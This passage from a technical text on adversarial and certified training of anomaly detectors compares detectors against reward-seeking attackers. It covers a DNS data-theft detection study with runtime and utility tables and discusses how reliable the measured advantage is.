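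Raising the limit on the attacker during training protects the defender against attacks outside the original limit, but it does not ensure that the search finds the best attack within that limit. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) tested raising the limit from 8/255 to 10/255 partway through training. For one method, robust accuracy rose from 50.7 to 51.1 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.1 to 78.8 per cent.

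All these studies measure robustness with gradient-based attacks. If those attacks miss the same adversarial examples as the attacks used in training, a better search could help more than the reported figures suggest. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact, but that the resulting networks are robust in practice, at least to the kind of change used in training.

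### Certified training

Certified training replaces the attack with an upper bound on the worst case. The bound is an explicit formula, like the layer-by-layer bounds in exact solvers, so the defender can compute its gradient without searching for an attack. The true worst case can still rise while the bound falls, but never above the bound.

The weighted detector from the start of this section shows the difference. Under the relaxation that lets the middle ReLU unit's output be as high as x/2, the bound for a detector with weight q is 10 − 5q.

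| What training minimises | Final q | Value the defender sees | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility found by climbing from 2 GB | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| True maximum utility | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Upper bound | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Certified training with the upper bound leads to detector B, which is slightly worse than the optimum but much better than the result of local search. The bound also gives the defender a limit that no attack can exceed. Certified training does not produce the optimal detector because the bound there is 7.5, which overstates what an attack can achieve.

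*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when an attack fails, the network may be robust or the search may have missed a successful attack, and that when a certificate fails, the network may still be robust. If a detector has a false-positive limit, a loose bound may also lead training to use up the permitted false alarms on attacks that are not really profitable.

Lomuscio, Bunel and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. They train networks on a weighted average of the loss under an attack and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. This makes training less pessimistic, but the average may fall below the true worst case, so the defender needs a separate proof after training.

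### A detector trained against data theft

Petrova and colleagues apply adversarial training to an attacker who wants a large reward and a defender with a limit on false alarms. Their detector is a small ReLU network with three hidden layers, and it has 98 hidden units when there are three features. Each training round has four steps.

1. Estimate the attacker's best response with 256n random starts and hill climbing, as described earlier.
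2. Measure the false-positive rate on benign data.
3. Change the weights to lower −log c for this attack plus λ times the excess of the false-positive rate over its limit φ. If ordinary traffic mixes with the attack, average log c over that traffic.
4. Raise λ if the false-positive rate is above φ, and lower it, but never below zero, if the rate is below φ.

The attacker's reward doesn't appear in the third step because the attack is fixed by then, so changing the weights can't affect the reward. The logarithm avoids the saturation problem described earlier. When an attack is almost certain to escape, the slope of c with respect to the network's score is close to zero, but the slope of log c is close to one, so training can still adjust the weights.

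Training doesn't strictly enforce the limit on the false-positive rate. After about 250 rounds, the attacker's utility was close to its final value, but it then rose whenever the false-positive rate fell, and vice versa. Petrova and colleagues therefore keep every network from the run and deploy a random mixture of two whose combined false-positive rate meets the limit. They choose the pair with the lowest weighted average of estimated exploitabilities. They prove that a mixture's exploitability is at most the weighted average of its networks' true exploitabilities, but this doesn't guarantee that the average of the estimates is an upper bound.

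They compared this method with a linear program that divides the feature space into a grid and chooses a detection probability for each cell. The benign data were synthetic, the reward was the sum of the features, and φ was 5 per cent.

| Features | Grid steps per feature | Linear program | Network training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 s | 54 min |
| 2 | 80 | 5.6 s | 62 min |
| 3 | 12 | 4 min | 80 min |
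| 4 | 5 | 7 min | 99 min |
| 5 | 4 | 31 min | 99 min |
| 10 | – | over 24 h | 3.5 h |

With 20 features, training the network took just over 14 hours. Most of this time went to searching for the attacker's response, so Petrova and colleagues suggest running the search in parallel on graphics processors.

When the defender can observe the attacker's point directly, the closed-form detector from the first section gives nearly the optimal value. The attacker's estimated utility against the trained networks was on average 6.46 per cent above this value with 20 features. Against the linear program's detector, it was more than 15 per cent above with only five features. This larger gap is mostly due to the coarse grid, because a cell that contains much benign traffic must have a low detection probability, and the attacker can pick the most rewarding point in it. When ordinary traffic hides the attack,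 there is no near-optimal value to compare with, but the trained networks again did better than the linear program.

Petrova and colleagues used 20,000 real DNS queries, grouped by domain in 20-second windows, to compare their detector with four standard anomaly detectors. The features were total length, total entropy and the number of special symbols, and the attacker's reward was the length times the entropy. The chance of escape in the table is the utility divided by the reward.

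| Detector | Attacker's utility | Reward if undetected | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the attacker | 58.75 | 146.69 | 40% |
| Principal component analysis | 85.83 | 167.17 | 51% |
| Isolation Forest | 86.74 | 217.94 | 40% |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.38 | 188.22 | 46% |
| Cluster-based outlier factor | 131.00 | 231.61 | 57% |

The attacker gets 46 per cent more against the best standard detector than against the trained one. The chosen attack escapes the trained detector and the Isolation Forest equally often, but its reward is much smaller against the trained one. The standard detectors don't take the reward into account, so some of their false alarms are for unusual events that would be worth little to an attacker.

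### Whether the measured advantage is real

Each utility in the table is the best of 30,000 random samples, without hill climbing. Repeating the sampling gave almost the same result every time, but every run could have missed a better attack in a very small region.

To reverse the ranking, such an attack would have to be worth more than 85.83. With only three features, the search is unlikely to have missed so large a gap, so the trained detector is probably better. The size of its advantage is less certain. Training removed weaknesses that sampling and hill climbing could find, so the remaining ones are more likely to be hard to find by sampling. The standard detectors had no such training, so sampling may underestimate the attacker's utility more for the trained detector than for the others.

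The results with 20 features are harder to trust. Petrova and colleagues used 2,000 samples per feature, or 40,000 in all. If each feature ranges from 0 to 10, as the benign data suggest, the reward can be as high as 200. Only about one of the 40,000 samples would then have a reward above 150, so the evaluation hardly tests the most rewarding attacks, where a given shortfall in detection harms the defender most. The true regret could be well above 6.46 per cent.

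Hill climbing from the best samples would be an easy improvement. Petrova and colleagues left it out of the evaluation because the linear program's detectors are constant within each grid cell and so have no useful gradient, but it would work on the trained networks. An exact solver could improve the results further. If the defender observes the attack directly, the three-feature problem involves two networks with 98 ReLU units each, and solvers have handled larger networks with five inputs. If ordinary traffic hides the attack, representing that traffic with 100 typical amounts would raise the total to 19,600 units, making a certified bound much harder to obtain.
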